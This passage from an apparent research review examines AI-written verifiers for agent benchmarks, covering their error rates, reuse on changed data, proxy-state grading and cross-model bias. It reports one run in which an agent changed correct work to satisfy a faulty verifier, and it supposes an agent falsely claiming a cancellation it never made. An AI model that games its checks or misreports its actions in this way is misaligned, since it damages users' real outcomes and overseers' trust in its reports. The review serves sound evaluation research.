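GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.1, in the harness that all 19 models used. The verifiers it wrote accepted 67.4% of valid cases and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in that harness and 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result in the study. The table gives averages for the 19 models by type of task.

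| What the verifier checks | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions and resulting state | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code changes | 40.2% | 90.6% |

On the state tasks, even GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 31.0% of valid cases and rejected 98.1% of invalid ones. At those rates, an agent that truly succeeded half the time would get a pass rate of about 16% (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.019).

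In records from nine models, between 88% and 96% of the false fails came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected every case, and more than half accepted every valid case. A single known correct solution would be enough to catch a verifier that rejects everything, but new tasks often come without such a solution.

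The models could test their draft verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but these solutions often relied on the same mistaken assumption as the verifier. In one task, which involved a bug in the Django web framework, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and all four valid cases made one. The model's own test patch changed a different file, so it passed and did not reveal the verifier's error. Yin and colleagues also examined eight verifiers that the model had submitted without ever seeing a correct solution pass.

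### Getting the target state by doing the task

A verifier's author can carry out the task and record the final state instead of guessing it. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for a τ²-bench task in which a customer had ordered the wrong earbuds. The agent had to exchange them for a pair with the requested water resistance, choosing the cheapest other pair in the same order.

Working in Claude Code, the model wrote its verifier in four steps:

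1. It made the correct exchange in the task environment.
2. It saved the resulting state.
3. It wrote a verifier that checks the details of an attempt's exchange and compares the resulting state with the target. The verifier could use the saved state if it couldn't recreate the target.
4. It tried the verifier on six examples, using a local substitute for the environment. The correct exchange passed, and the incorrect, empty and malformed examples failed.

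In the common harness, the same model planned a similar comparison, but a missing system command blocked its local tests. The model wrote down the exchange that should produce the target state but never ran it successfully. At grading time, the verifier had no usable target state to compare with, and the records don't show exactly why.

| Where the model wrote the verifier | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected |
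|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| Common harness | 0 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The verifier in the second row rejected everything, so its eight correct rejections are no evidence of quality. Recording a real result worked well here, but it requires the verifier's author to solve the task. If the author misunderstands the request, the target result will contain that mistake.

### The same instruction with different data

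A verifier saves more money if evaluators can reuse it when the starting data change. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 tasks in office services such as Slack and the project tracker Linear. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two verifiers per task. The researchers then changed the starting data so that the correct result was different, but kept the instructions and verifiers the same.

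One instruction asked the agent to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. The status was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the new data. One of Pro's verifiers had "Active" hardcoded, so it failed an attempt that correctly left the plot dormant and passed one that wrongly changed it to active. Pro's other verifier read the status from the data before the attempt and graded both correctly.

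Each model wrote 96 verifiers. On the new data, 82 of Flash's and 79 of Pro's graded every case correctly, including one that repeated the old answer. Most of the others had already made errors on the original data. When verifiers were written specifically for the new data, 82 of Flash's and 86 of Pro's graded every case correctly, so reusing the old ones made little difference.

These verifiers accepted about 90% of the valid results, far more than the state verifiers in VerifierBench did. One likely reason is that Ning and colleagues let each verifier read the data from before and after the attempt, whereas most of VerifierBench's state verifiers received a record of the agent's actions and had to replay them to see the result. The tasks and models also differed.

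The study also compared Flash's verifiers with Flash as a live judge that could query the same data. The test used 36 correct results and 99 with deliberate errors in collections of items.

| Grader | Incorrect results passed | Correct results passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier written in advance | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| Live judge | 31.7% | 98.6% |

The live judge was more accurate than the verifiers on final states that agents had actually produced, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) of 99.0% against 92.1%. In a timing test, a verifier typically took 0.6 seconds and the judge 20.7 seconds. Writing and running a verifier typically became cheaper than using the judge after about 12 checks with Flash and 10 with Pro.

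An outdated verifier can also damage good work if agents act on its verdicts. In one run, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the result. Told only that its work had not been accepted, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier passed them.

### A state inferred from tool calls

Generated verifiers and judges with tools still need a working environment, and a simulated airline or shop is expensive to build and change. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated environment's database with language models, in a method called Proxy State-Based Evaluation. A written scenario gives the user's goal, the facts known to the user and the system, and the expected final state and agent behaviour.

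Suppose the scenario contains a confirmed reservation and the agent calls a tool to cancel it. One model simulates the tool and returns a result. Another model, the state tracker, reads the interaction so far and changes the reservation's status to "cancelled" in a structured record. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* calls this record a proxy state because there is no database and the tracker infers the state from tool calls. When the conversation ends, a model judge compares the proxy state and the agent's behaviour with the scenario. An agent that claims to have cancelled the reservation without calling the tool should therefore fail.

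The judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time, and the simulators invented almost no facts when the scenarios were carefully written. But agreement on verdicts doesn't show that the simulated tools behave like the real software. A real system might refuse a payment, deny permission or send an automatic email, and the simulation includes such events only if the scenario or the model simulating the tool supplies them.

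The method also lacks the independent record that a real database provides. A proxy state contains only what the tracker recorded, so if the tracker misses a change, there is no database that would show the error. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a match between two real databases, although it may be good enough for comparing early versions of an agent.

### Testing the verifiers

*Veritas* and *VerifierBench* measure verifiers' agreement with official checks, which can themselves be wrong. If an official check gives the wrong verdict on 5 of 100 attempts, a perfect verifier would agree with it on 95, while a verifier that makes the same five errors would agree on all 100 and score higher.

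Both teams therefore tested the official checks on attempts they already knew should pass or fail. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues removed a step or changed a value in each reference solution, which should make it fail. They also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, which should not affect the verdict. The official check judged every attempt correctly on only 89 of 146 tasks. On 33 others, it passed at least one of the wrong attempts, and on the remaining 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. The researchers used only tasks from the 89.

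Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their 267 original tasks because of faults in the benchmarks. These included all 37 tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench; 35 of those were excluded because a program counted skipped tests as passes. For the remaining tasks, they altered the official checks one condition at a time and confirmed that at least one of their cases exposed each change.

These tests find only the errors that someone thought to construct. Excluding tasks with faulty official checks may also make generated verifiers look better than they would on tasks that people find hard to check.

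Human labels provide a standard that doesn't depend on the official check. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generated verifiers agreed with people on 84.0% of judgements. Ning and colleagues instead had GPT-6 Astra review 195 results, and it agreed with their reference rules in 191 of the 192 cases it could decide. That agreement is useful evidence, but a model reviewer may misread an instruction in the same way as the model that wrote the verifier.

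When similar models do the task and write the check, both may also overlook the same requirement, so an attempt that misses it passes. Habits they share can distort comparisons between agents too. The Django verifier would have accepted fixes in the file where the model that wrote it expected them and failed equally good fixes elsewhere, so it could favour agents built on that model. *Veritas* and *VerifierBench* can't measure this effect because researchers constructed most or all of the attempts.

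Wang and colleagues' system reduces the risk by dividing the work between two agents. One writes the verifier, while the other, which can't see the verifier, produces a correct final state. Each then reviews the other's work. This stops either agent from copying the other's mistake, but two agents built on the same model could still make the same mistake independently. Using models from different developers would probably help.

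In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) add human review to automated task writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 tasks together with their environments, expected results and verifiers. A separate agent checked the tasks, which needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair each, and people reviewed those that passed. Each accepted task took one to two hours and cost $35 to $40, which is not especially cheap for automated work, though it includes inventing the task.

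Claude Sonnet 4.6 then came second among the 11 models tested on these tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and only 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The results can't show whether writing the tasks gave it an advantage. Evaluators could find out by having people label attempts by models from several developers, then comparing the verifiers' false-pass and false-fail rates for each model.
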